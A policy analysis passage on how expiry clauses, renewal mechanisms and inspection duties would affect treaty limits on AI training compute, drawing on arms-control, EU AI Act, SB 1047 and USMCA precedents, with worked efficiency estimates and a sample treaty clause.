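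The table shows how much computation a developer would need to match a system that took 10^26 FLOP on the day the parties signed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^18 |

If the computing requirement shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years and about 59,000 in ten. After ten years, a single H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, could do the computation in about seven weeks. This assumes the chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. At a factor of 6 a year, one chip would need little more than an hour after ten years. That is hard to believe, which is a good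 reason not to extend any of these rates over ten years.

The gains also seem uneven. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. The computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's gain in training efficiency to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which today's language models use. At the scale of 2023 training runs, that switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, out of a total factor of about 3,360. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

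If progress continues in this way, a threshold could stay roughly right for several years and then become outdated within months of one discovery. A fixed end date would therefore probably come too early or too late. The same research suggests that some savings are larger in larger runs, so a treaty that kept runs small might also make its threshold go out of date more slowly.

None of these estimates fully captures the gains that developers make after training. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges this as a weakness, since a limit on training does not restrict the computation a company uses later.

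### A loose limit compared with no limit

Critics often worry that compute thresholds will cover too much. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, object that a threshold meant for a few giant models will soon apply to many ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American reporting threshold. If a rule only requires reports, more companies have to file them each year, whether or not their systems are dangerous.

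A treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP has the opposite problem, because over time it permits more of the systems the parties meant to stop. An expiry clause can relieve companies of a reporting duty that has grown too broad, but if a ban has become too loose, a lapse removes it entirely. The end date helps only if it leads the parties to agree on a lower threshold.

Even a badly outdated ceiling restrains developers. With training runs growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, developers without a limit would gain a factor of 15 a year, while developers under a ceiling would gain only the factor of 3 from efficiency. Over five years, the total gain would be a factor of 243 under the ceiling and about 760,000 without it. Measured in powers of ten, the ceiling removes about 59 per cent of the growth, or 47 per cent if efficiency improves 6-fold a year. These factors do not measure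 danger directly, and some abilities may require large runs however good the methods become.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often a deadline would have to succeed. Suppose that:

- without a deadline, the parties never revise the ceiling;
- a successful renewal brings it fully up to date;
- after a lapse, developers quickly make up all the growth they had forgone;
- every tenfold increase does equal harm.

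An end date then reduces the expected harm only if it has at least a 59 per cent chance of producing the new number. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a 47 per cent chance is enough. All four assumptions are debatable. The required chance would be higher if the parties would sometimes revise the ceiling without a deadline, and lower if developers caught up only partly before a new limit took effect.

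### How large a run could get during a gap

Suppose a ceiling lapses just after it begins to restrain developers. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be about 2.2 times as large after six months and 6.5 times as large after 14 months, the length of the gap after START I expired.

| Growth in the largest run | Six months | 14 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 times a year | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold |
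| 3.6 times a year | 1.9-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 5 times a year | 2.2-fold | 6.5-fold |

Training compute may well grow more slowly than 5 times a year. Part of the growth so far has come from longer training, with the length of frontier runs increasing about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI thinks that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that point around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year.

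The supply of chips may slow growth further. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. As Epoch AI explains, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than this because much of the world's AI computing power is held by others. Once the leading developers hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more on total chip production.

A gap after a long treaty could be worse than any of these figures suggest. If the treaty limits training but not chips, companies can keep buying chips to run the models they already have. If their computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, it would be about 98 times as large after five years. They could use some of it for training as soon as the ceiling lapsed, and the first runs might be many times larger than the ceiling had allowed. A treaty would probably also reduce demand for chips, so the 98-fold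 estimate may be too high.

Even a short lapse might allow a training run above the old ceiling. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the speed assumed above, it would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under two days and one of 10^27 in less than three weeks. No company could train that fast in practice, because it has customers to serve and large runs often break down. But even at a tenth of that speed, the six weeks for which the American cybersecurity law lapsed in 2025 would be long enough for a run at twice the old ceiling.

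### Why a model outlasts the gap

Loading stored warheads takes from days, for bombers, to several years, for empty American silos. Training a large model takes weeks or months if the data centre already exists. If it doesn't, it has to be built first, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. So a compute limit does not necessarily fail faster than a limit on warheads.

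Recovering from a lapse is much harder for an AI compute threshold than for warhead limits, though. When limits on warheads return, crews can take the extra ones off their missiles, and inspectors can check a sample. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, so inspectors would have great difficulty confirming that every copy had been deleted. If the owner has published the model, nobody can withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded.

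A state that trained a model during the lapse would not have broken any promise. The parties could agree afterwards to ban the model's use, but they would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. MIRI's draft warns that this would require more invasive measures. It adds that a system able to do much of the work of AI research could find more efficient training methods, which would compensate for limits on hardware. A single lapse could therefore make the next threshold go out of date faster.

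The developers that gain most from a short gap will be those with chips, electricity and a run ready to start. They can prepare without breaking the treaty. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP under a ceiling of 10^26, save it, and resume training the day after the ceiling expired. (The drafters could forbid this, but they would have to show that a company had planned to continue when it stopped.)

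*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, American companies would have the advantage during a lapse of a few months. A country that still has to build large data centres could make little use of the lapse unless it started building before the expiry date, so it has a reason to do that.

The parties might restrain themselves for a while, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after their first missile limits lapsed. But those two governments could count each other's launchers by satellite. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but they can't easily show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government that suspected its rival of training would have little evidence either way, and it might start its own training run as a precaution.

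If systems above the ceiling turn out to be harmless, a lapse does little damage and people get useful products sooner. But the parties may not know whether a system is dangerous until someone has trained it.

### Whether the monitoring could restart

Reports would be easier to restart than inspections, because a company can describe past training runs later if it kept the records. A government could use its own law to require companies to keep those records even while the treaty was out of force, although other governments would have only the companies' word for what the records contained.

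A lapse would make it harder to keep track of chips. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the treaty lapsed, owners could move their chips, and the register of chips would become inaccurate.

New chips would be a bigger problem than chips that moved. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5 times a year, about 37 per cent of the stock at the end of a six-month gap will have been added during the gap. After a 14-month gap, the share is about two thirds. These figures ignore chips that wear out and assume that demand keeps growing at the present rate. By contrast, when American inspectors returned to Russia in 2011, both countries had been reducing their arsenals for years.

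A few missing chips matter more when the ceiling is lower. About 290 H100s running for 100 days would be enough to break MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Breaking a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 29,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide.

The chip industry's concentration would help inspectors rebuild the register. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The companies' sales records could show where most of the new chips had gone first, but resold and smuggled chips would still be missing. In its draft, MIRI also doubts that remote checks can work on chips whose location is unknown, since an owner could refuse to install the software the checks require.

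### How long the proposed treaties would last

Few proposals say much about how an AI limit should end. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the early ones concentrated on the restrictions themselves. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out a worldwide moratorium based partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

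MIRI's November 2025 draft has no end date, and a party would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. The limits are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Evidence for that might include broad agreement that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and a research field with years of success solving related problems.

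In its draft, MIRI accepts that a shorter halt of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but says it might not be enough. Nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, so MIRI would prefer a treaty that governments can end early to one that runs out before the work is done. This argument is persuasive if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. But a government that thinks the danger is small or speculative would be accepting a permanent restriction on an industry it wants to develop.

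MIRI's proposed treaty would deal with outdated terms in other ways. A technical body could change the thresholds, subject to a veto by the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training. MIRI says that without this restriction, the smallest group of chips inspectors have to watch would shrink to a third of its size every year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Many researchers would find the restriction harder to accept than the compute limit. It might also fail, since a few people with ordinary equipment can come up with a useful idea.

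MIRI's scheme has one short time limit. The head of the technical body can change key thresholds in an emergency, but after 30 days the change needs the council's approval. If the council does not agree, the old threshold presumably returns. Putting an expiry date on a change to the threshold is much safer than putting one on the threshold itself, because a threshold still applies after the change expires. But either the United States or China could block a lower threshold, so the treaty could still be stuck with an outdated number.

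*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a treaty that would end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or terminate it. A party could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

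The paper chooses a fixed term even though it rates that option low on its main criterion, which is how accurately a way of ending the limit tracks the real risk. A fixed term does better on precedent and on ease of verification, since anyone can check the date. The paper chooses it largely to give the new organisation time to write better conditions.

As written, the proposal is weakest at the end of the fifth year, when extending the limit requires the parties' agreement. The paper assumes that the parties include China and all NATO members. A government that wanted the limit to end could reject the proposed conditions and then refuse the extension. The paper also suggests letting a chosen group of parties decide, which would prevent a veto by smaller parties but probably not by China or the United States.

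The limit would also have become looser by then without a vote. If the computation needed to train a given system falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run at the limit after five years would produce a system that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. After the two-year extension, the factor would be about 2,200. The paper recognises that a compute limit would not stop AI from improving, but it does not work out what this means for a limit that stays the same for seven years.

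### The case for end dates on AI rules

The clearest case for end dates in domestic AI law comes from people who want less regulation. Dickinson and Frazier argue that a sunset clause reverses the burden of proof, so that supporters who want to keep a rule have to show that it reduces risk. They would pair it with a sunrise clause, which delays a rule until the government can enforce it. Even so, they expect legislators to write few laws of this kind and would rather leave most AI disputes to the courts.

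Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, is more open about the risks. Like Berman, he worries that opponents will accept a rule because it is due for review and then see it made permanent. He adds that companies may not know how much to spend on complying with a rule that could soon disappear. He thinks clear criteria and independent evaluators could solve both problems. They could improve the review, but a legislature could still ignore it.

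None of these sources has an example of an AI threshold that expired. Dickinson and Frazier draw on elevators, furniture and copyright law, and the treaty proposals draw mainly on arms control. A furniture standard can lapse for six months without much loss, but this is less likely to be true of a ban on dangerous training runs.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a government AI testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, and anyone who deployed such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it had not become law by February 2026.

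The end date would do little to keep the threshold current over seven years. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match the original systems with about 4.6 × 10^22 operations by the end of that period. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it. The secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, so legislators would at least have up-to-date information when the programme came up for renewal.

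The bill is also unclear about what would happen after a lapse. It ends the programme but not the ban on deploying a system without taking part in it. Under a literal reading, nobody could then lawfully deploy a new system above the threshold, because there would be no programme to join. A court would more likely decide that the ban had ended too. Congress could settle the question by stating in the bill which reading it intends.

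LawAI, a legal research institute, shares the worry about outdated numbers but reaches a different answer, that governments should be able to update the definitions quickly and regularly. Its 2025 comments accept that any threshold will become obsolete, partly because developers can now improve models by having them compute for longer on each answer. The European Union's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend the threshold, under a power that itself comes up for renewal.

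## Ways to write an end date that leaves no gap

The EU's AI Act sets an end date for the European Commission's power to change the compute threshold, but not for the threshold itself. Treaty drafters could divide a rule in other ways, so that one part expires and the rest stays in force. But most ways of preventing a gap also give the side that prefers the existing terms a reason to delay changing them.

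### The EU's five-year power

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission must amend the figure "when necessary" to keep up with better training methods and hardware. It can also designate a model trained with less compute that is just as capable, which limits the harm from an outdated figure.

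The power to amend the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, it then renews automatically for five years at a time unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before a term ends. The Commission must report on the power nine months before the end of the term. Its first report is due by about the start of November 2028, and Parliament and the Council have until about the start of May 2029 to object. If either does, the Commission loses the power, and the threshold presumably stays in force at its current level until legislators change the law themselves.

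So far the arrangement has not kept the threshold up to date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months. When the EU amended the AI Act that July, it rewrote parts of Article 97 but did not change the threshold.

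This suggests that an update is easily delayed when the duty to make it has no deadline. It isn't evidence about tacit renewal, because the first term runs until 2029.

A treaty could apply tacit renewal directly to its ceiling: "The ceiling continues for successive terms of two years unless a party objects at least six months before a term ends." This would prevent the ceiling from lapsing through a government's indifference, so it might have kept New START in force, but a government could still end the ceiling by objecting. A party that likes the ceiling would also have no need to negotiate, because the ceiling continues if no one objects.

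### Keeping the old number until the new one is ready

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency had issued no regulation by the first date, the old definition would have remained "operative until the regulation is adopted", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as CalMatters records, so the fallback was never tested.

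The treaty equivalent is "The last ceiling applies until a new one takes effect." This leaves no gap, but it puts no pressure on a party that prefers the old number. That lack of pressure would have mattered less in California, because the agency had a legal duty to issue the regulation and a court might have ordered it to. No court can order two governments to agree on a number, so a government that prefers 10^26 can keep it indefinitely by refusing every proposal.

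SB 1047's definition also included dollar figures, which were to rise with inflation each year without any new decision. A treaty could index its ceiling similarly, lowering it each year by the estimated gain in training efficiency. But inflation has an official statistic, while estimates of the efficiency gain differ so widely that after two years the highest would put the ceiling at one-ninth of the level set by the lowest. The parties would probably argue about the index instead of the ceiling.

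### A review ten years before the end

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect on 1 July 2020, combines an end date with a very long warning. The first Trump administration had asked for a five-year expiry clause. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that it would repeatedly disrupt investment decisions, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026).

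The compromise was Article 34.7 of the USMCA, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023). The agreement ends after 16 years unless each head of government confirms in writing that their country wants another 16. They must first answer after six years. If any of them does not confirm, ministers must hold "a joint review every year" for the rest of the term, and the three governments can still extend the agreement at any time. No earlier U.S. free trade agreement had such a provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*.

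At the first joint review on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the USMCA, but the United States declined to renew it in its current form. Tariff preferences, rules of origin and dispute settlement all continued, according to the National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews*, and Washington had not given notice of withdrawal. The clause prevented a sudden gap because the agreement runs until 1 July 2036 even without an extension.

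The review's value as pressure is harder to judge. Percival's *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (2026) reported that in mid-November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back". On 27 November Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said that her government had resolved about 90 American complaints about trade barriers. The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026) reported that American officials had not commented on that list and that the wider talks remained open. The United States was also imposing tariffs under its own laws at the time, so Mexico may have been responding to those more than to the review.

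The American refusal did Washington little harm, because the agreement had ten years left. It did more harm to companies deciding where to build factories. A law firm's article, Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026), warns that the United States could use the yearly reviews to extract concessions. A rolling review thus puts pressure mainly on whoever most values certainty. In a compute treaty, that would probably be the government that most wants a limit.

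Brookings considers the review a procedural success but regrets how the governments used it. They had a list of possible updates, on subjects from dispute settlement to AI, but spent much of the review on steel tariffs, migration and fentanyl. Governments reviewing a compute ceiling could also spend much of their time on other disputes, since they would have plenty of them.

The USMCA's review schedule is far too slow for a compute ceiling. If training efficiency tripled every year, then by the first review, after six years, the ceiling would permit systems that would have needed 729 times as much computation when it was set. If the schedule were scaled down to a two-year term, the first review would come in month 9.

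### Ending the number but keeping the inspectors

A treaty can also let its ceiling expire while everything else continues: "The ceiling ends on 31 December 2029. The duties to report and to admit inspectors apply to every training run above 10^25 FLOP, whether or not a ceiling is in force." The second sentence gives these duties their own threshold, so nobody can argue that they expired with the ceiling.

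The members of the coffee agreements ended up with something like this without planning it. Twice, their organization continued after its quotas ended, but members agreed on new quotas only the first time. Keeping the organization made new quotas easier to adopt but didn't make members want them.

This device keeps more of the deadline's pressure than the others do. A government that fears an open race still faces one when the date arrives, though it may fear the race a little less if it can see what its rivals are training. But inspectors could watch a 10^27 FLOP training run and have no grounds to object. Legislators might also ask why they are paying for inspections that enforce no limit.

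The reporting threshold would also become outdated, as the EU's has. Each year more training runs would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and some capable systems would need less compute than that. The parties would need an easy way to revise the threshold, perhaps by majority vote. Governments may accept being outvoted on a duty to report more readily than on a ban.

### Duties and permits that outlast the treaty

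An inspection duty with no end date still ends if the treaty does, for example when one of its two parties withdraws. A survival clause can cover that case: "The duties to report and to admit inspectors continue for 24 months after this treaty ends for any reason."

Most survival clauses in investment treaties seem to apply only when one government gives notice of termination, as Letizia explains. A clause that copies this wording might not cover a treaty that simply expires. Other survival clauses refer only to "termination", and in *Bahgat v. Egypt* an arbitral tribunal read one of these to cover a treaty that both governments had agreed to end.

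The law is less settled on whether governments can cancel a survival clause together. In May 2020, 23 EU countries signed an agreement that ended their investment treaties with one another and the survival clauses in them, including clauses already running after earlier terminations. Supporters say the states that made a treaty control its terms. Opponents say the clauses exist to protect investors from suddenly losing their rights in this way. A compute treaty would mostly avoid the problem, because its survival clause would give rights to governments, not companies. The clause would bind a government that left the treaty on its own, but the governments could cancel it if they all agreed.

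Companies, however, can enforce a surviving duty more easily than states can. Investors can usually take a government to a tribunal, while a state shut out of a data centre could only protest or retaliate. A government that has already left the treaty also has less future cooperation to lose by refusing access. Like the submarine rules of 1930, the surviving duty may preserve a legal standard without making anyone obey it. Letting only the inspections survive takes little pressure off the deadline, but a ceiling that survived for two years would in effect delay the deadline by two years.

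Training runs already under way need a run-off clause. When the USMCA replaced NAFTA, the older North American trade agreement, its drafters let panels finish reviewing earlier trade decisions under NAFTA's rules. The International Trade Administration's text also required the secretariat to keep serving those panels until each had issued its decision and completed its review. A run-off clause for training would similarly need to keep inspectors in place until they had finished inspecting those runs.

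Such a clause could read: "A training run that a party has approved keeps the terms of its approval, including its maximum size, until the approval ends. No approval may last more than nine months. Further training of the same model counts as part of the run." This would let a developer finish an approved run if the parties lower the ceiling, and would stop it from immediately training a saved model past the old limit if the ceiling lapses. Nine months should be enough, since Epoch AI doubts that longer runs are worthwhile.

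The clause barely changes the pressure on governments, but developers could abuse it by collecting approvals just before a lower ceiling took effect. American intelligence agencies gained nine months under Section 702 from an approval issued shortly before the end date. To prevent this, the parties could stop approving runs above the new ceiling on the day they agree on it. The clause also can't stop a developer from abandoning a saved model after a lapse and training a bigger one from scratch.

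### A clause for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

No single device preserves both the limit and the pressure, but drafters can combine several of them. The following clause gives the ceiling a two-year term and the monitoring none:

1. No party shall permit a training run above 10^26 FLOP. This ceiling applies for 24 months from the day the treaty takes effect.
2. The parties shall open talks on the next ceiling by the end of month 12.
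3. A party that wants a different ceiling, or none, shall give written notice by the end of month 18. If no party gives notice, the ceiling continues for another 24 months on the same timetable.
4. If a party has given notice and the parties have not agreed on a new ceiling by the end of month 24, the last ceiling continues for 12 months and then ends. If every party that gave notice withdraws it during that time, a new 24-month term begins.
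5. The duties to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP and to admit inspectors have no end date. They apply whether or not a ceiling is in force.
6. Training runs that a party has already approved keep the terms of their approval for up to nine months.

Suppose the treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028.

| Date | Month | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 0 | The ceiling, reports and inspections begin |
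| 31 December 2028 | 12 | Last day to open talks |
| 30 June 2029 | 18 | Last day to give notice; with no notice, the ceiling will run to the end of 2031 |
| 31 December 2029 | 24 | The first term ends; if the parties are still negotiating after a notice, 10^26 stays in force |
| 31 December 2030 | 36 | Without an agreement, the ceiling ends; reports and inspections continue |

Giving notice starts a process that can end the ceiling for everyone. A government that wants a lower ceiling but fears a lapse may therefore not give notice and instead argue its case in the talks, where the other side can ignore it. As a result, the notices will come mostly from governments that could accept having no ceiling. Paragraph 4 reduces this problem a little by letting governments change their minds after giving notice.

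### Ratification delay and deadlock

The clause deals fairly well with slow legislatures. If negotiators agree on the last day of month 24 and ratification takes ten months, as it did for New START, the new ceiling takes effect in month 34, while the old one is still in force. The extra year would also have covered the seven-month gap between the naval treaties.

The gap after START I lasted 14 months, so the same delays here would leave two months with no ceiling. Inspectors would still be working, though, unlike in 2010.

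Drafters could mostly avoid a gap by putting the ceiling in an annex that governments can revise without ratification. Or they could let the old ceiling run for six more months after the parties sign a new one. That extension needs a firm limit, because governments may sign an agreement that never enters into force, as happened with SALT II.

A delay at the start is easier to miss. The 24 months begin only when the treaty takes effect, so slow ratification doesn't shorten the term, but the threshold becomes outdated in the meantime. If legislatures take a year to ratify and efficiency triples in that time, the threshold will start out three times as loose as negotiators intended.

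If the parties cannot agree on the number, the clause extends the old ceiling for only one year. Suppose state A is content with 10^26 and state B gives notice that it wants 3 × 10^25. The old ceiling continues after month 24, so A will probably treat month 36 as the real deadline, much as Congress came to treat March 2027 as the real deadline for Section 702. A will then make an offer only if it believes that B would let the ceiling end.

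Waiting also favours A, since an unchanged ceiling gets looser as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in month 36 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. The drafters could reverse this by lowering the ceiling to 10^25 FLOP during the extra year, which would roughly cancel the first two years' gains. A would then have a strong reason to settle by month 24. But B could get the lower ceiling by sitting out the talks, and A might refuse to sign a treaty with that clause.

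### A party that wants no limit

If A wants no ceiling, it can say so by month 18 and wait for the ceiling to end. The other parties get at least 18 months' warning, and they can still inspect A's data centres afterwards. That is much more than the parties to New START had. But the clause cannot make A accept a limit, and A doesn't have to admit that it wants no ceiling. It could propose a ceiling of 10^30 FLOP, refuse to compromise, and blame the others when the talks fail.

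If the treaty has many parties, the drafters might let the ceiling continue among those who still want it, as the USMCA does when a member withdraws. This could work if the objecting state has few data centres, but if it is the United States or China, the others may not stay bound for long. A majority vote to extend the treaty, such as the one available to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 1995, helps only if the outvoted states would rather stay than leave. The wording of an end date can't make them want to stay. A permanent ceiling would face the same problem, because states that objected to it could give notice and withdraw.

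### A party that shuts out inspectors

Paragraph 5 keeps the duty to admit inspectors in force, so a government that bars them has broken the treaty and the other governments may respond. But the paragraph cannot force a government to let inspectors in. Russia refused inspections under New START years before the treaty was due to expire, and neither a later end date nor a permanent duty would have changed that.

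The drafters could add a penalty that takes effect automatically unless the parties vote to stop it, like snapback in the Iran deal. A government determined to resist would dispute whether the penalty was valid, as Iran and Russia have done. Letting the other parties suspend the ceiling for themselves would be simpler, but the offending government might want them to do that.

The treaty should require each party to maintain any national law that inspectors need to enter private data centres for as long as the inspection duty lasts. If such a law expired earlier, say in month 20, the party could end up in breach without having chosen to be. A divided legislature might still fail to renew the law in time, but the government could not claim that the treaty allowed the interruption.

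### What each side would still object to

People who rely on deadlines to force negotiations would say that the extra year makes month 24 meaningless, and would probably shorten it to the few months that ratification takes. They would also object to renewal by silence. The USMCA requires each head of government to confirm an extension in writing, so leaders at least have to consider the question.

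Those who fear a legal vacuum would object that one government can still end the ceiling for everybody at month 36. Permanent inspections would then let its rivals see the race accurately but not stop it. These critics would rather use California's wording and keep the last ceiling until a new one is ready, since even an outdated ceiling restrains developers.

People who expect routine extensions would worry most about paragraph 3. If every government finds it easier to say nothing, the ceiling could renew silently twice and still be 10^26 FLOP after six years, when it might permit nearly everything the parties had meant to prevent. Allowing only one silent renewal in a row would prevent this, but it would also restore a date on which an indifferent government could let the ceiling lapse. A milder remedy is to have the treaty's inspectors publish, before each notice date, an estimate of what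 a run of 10^26 FLOP can now produce. Governments could ignore the estimate, but they would find it harder to claim that the ceiling still allowed only what it had allowed when they signed.
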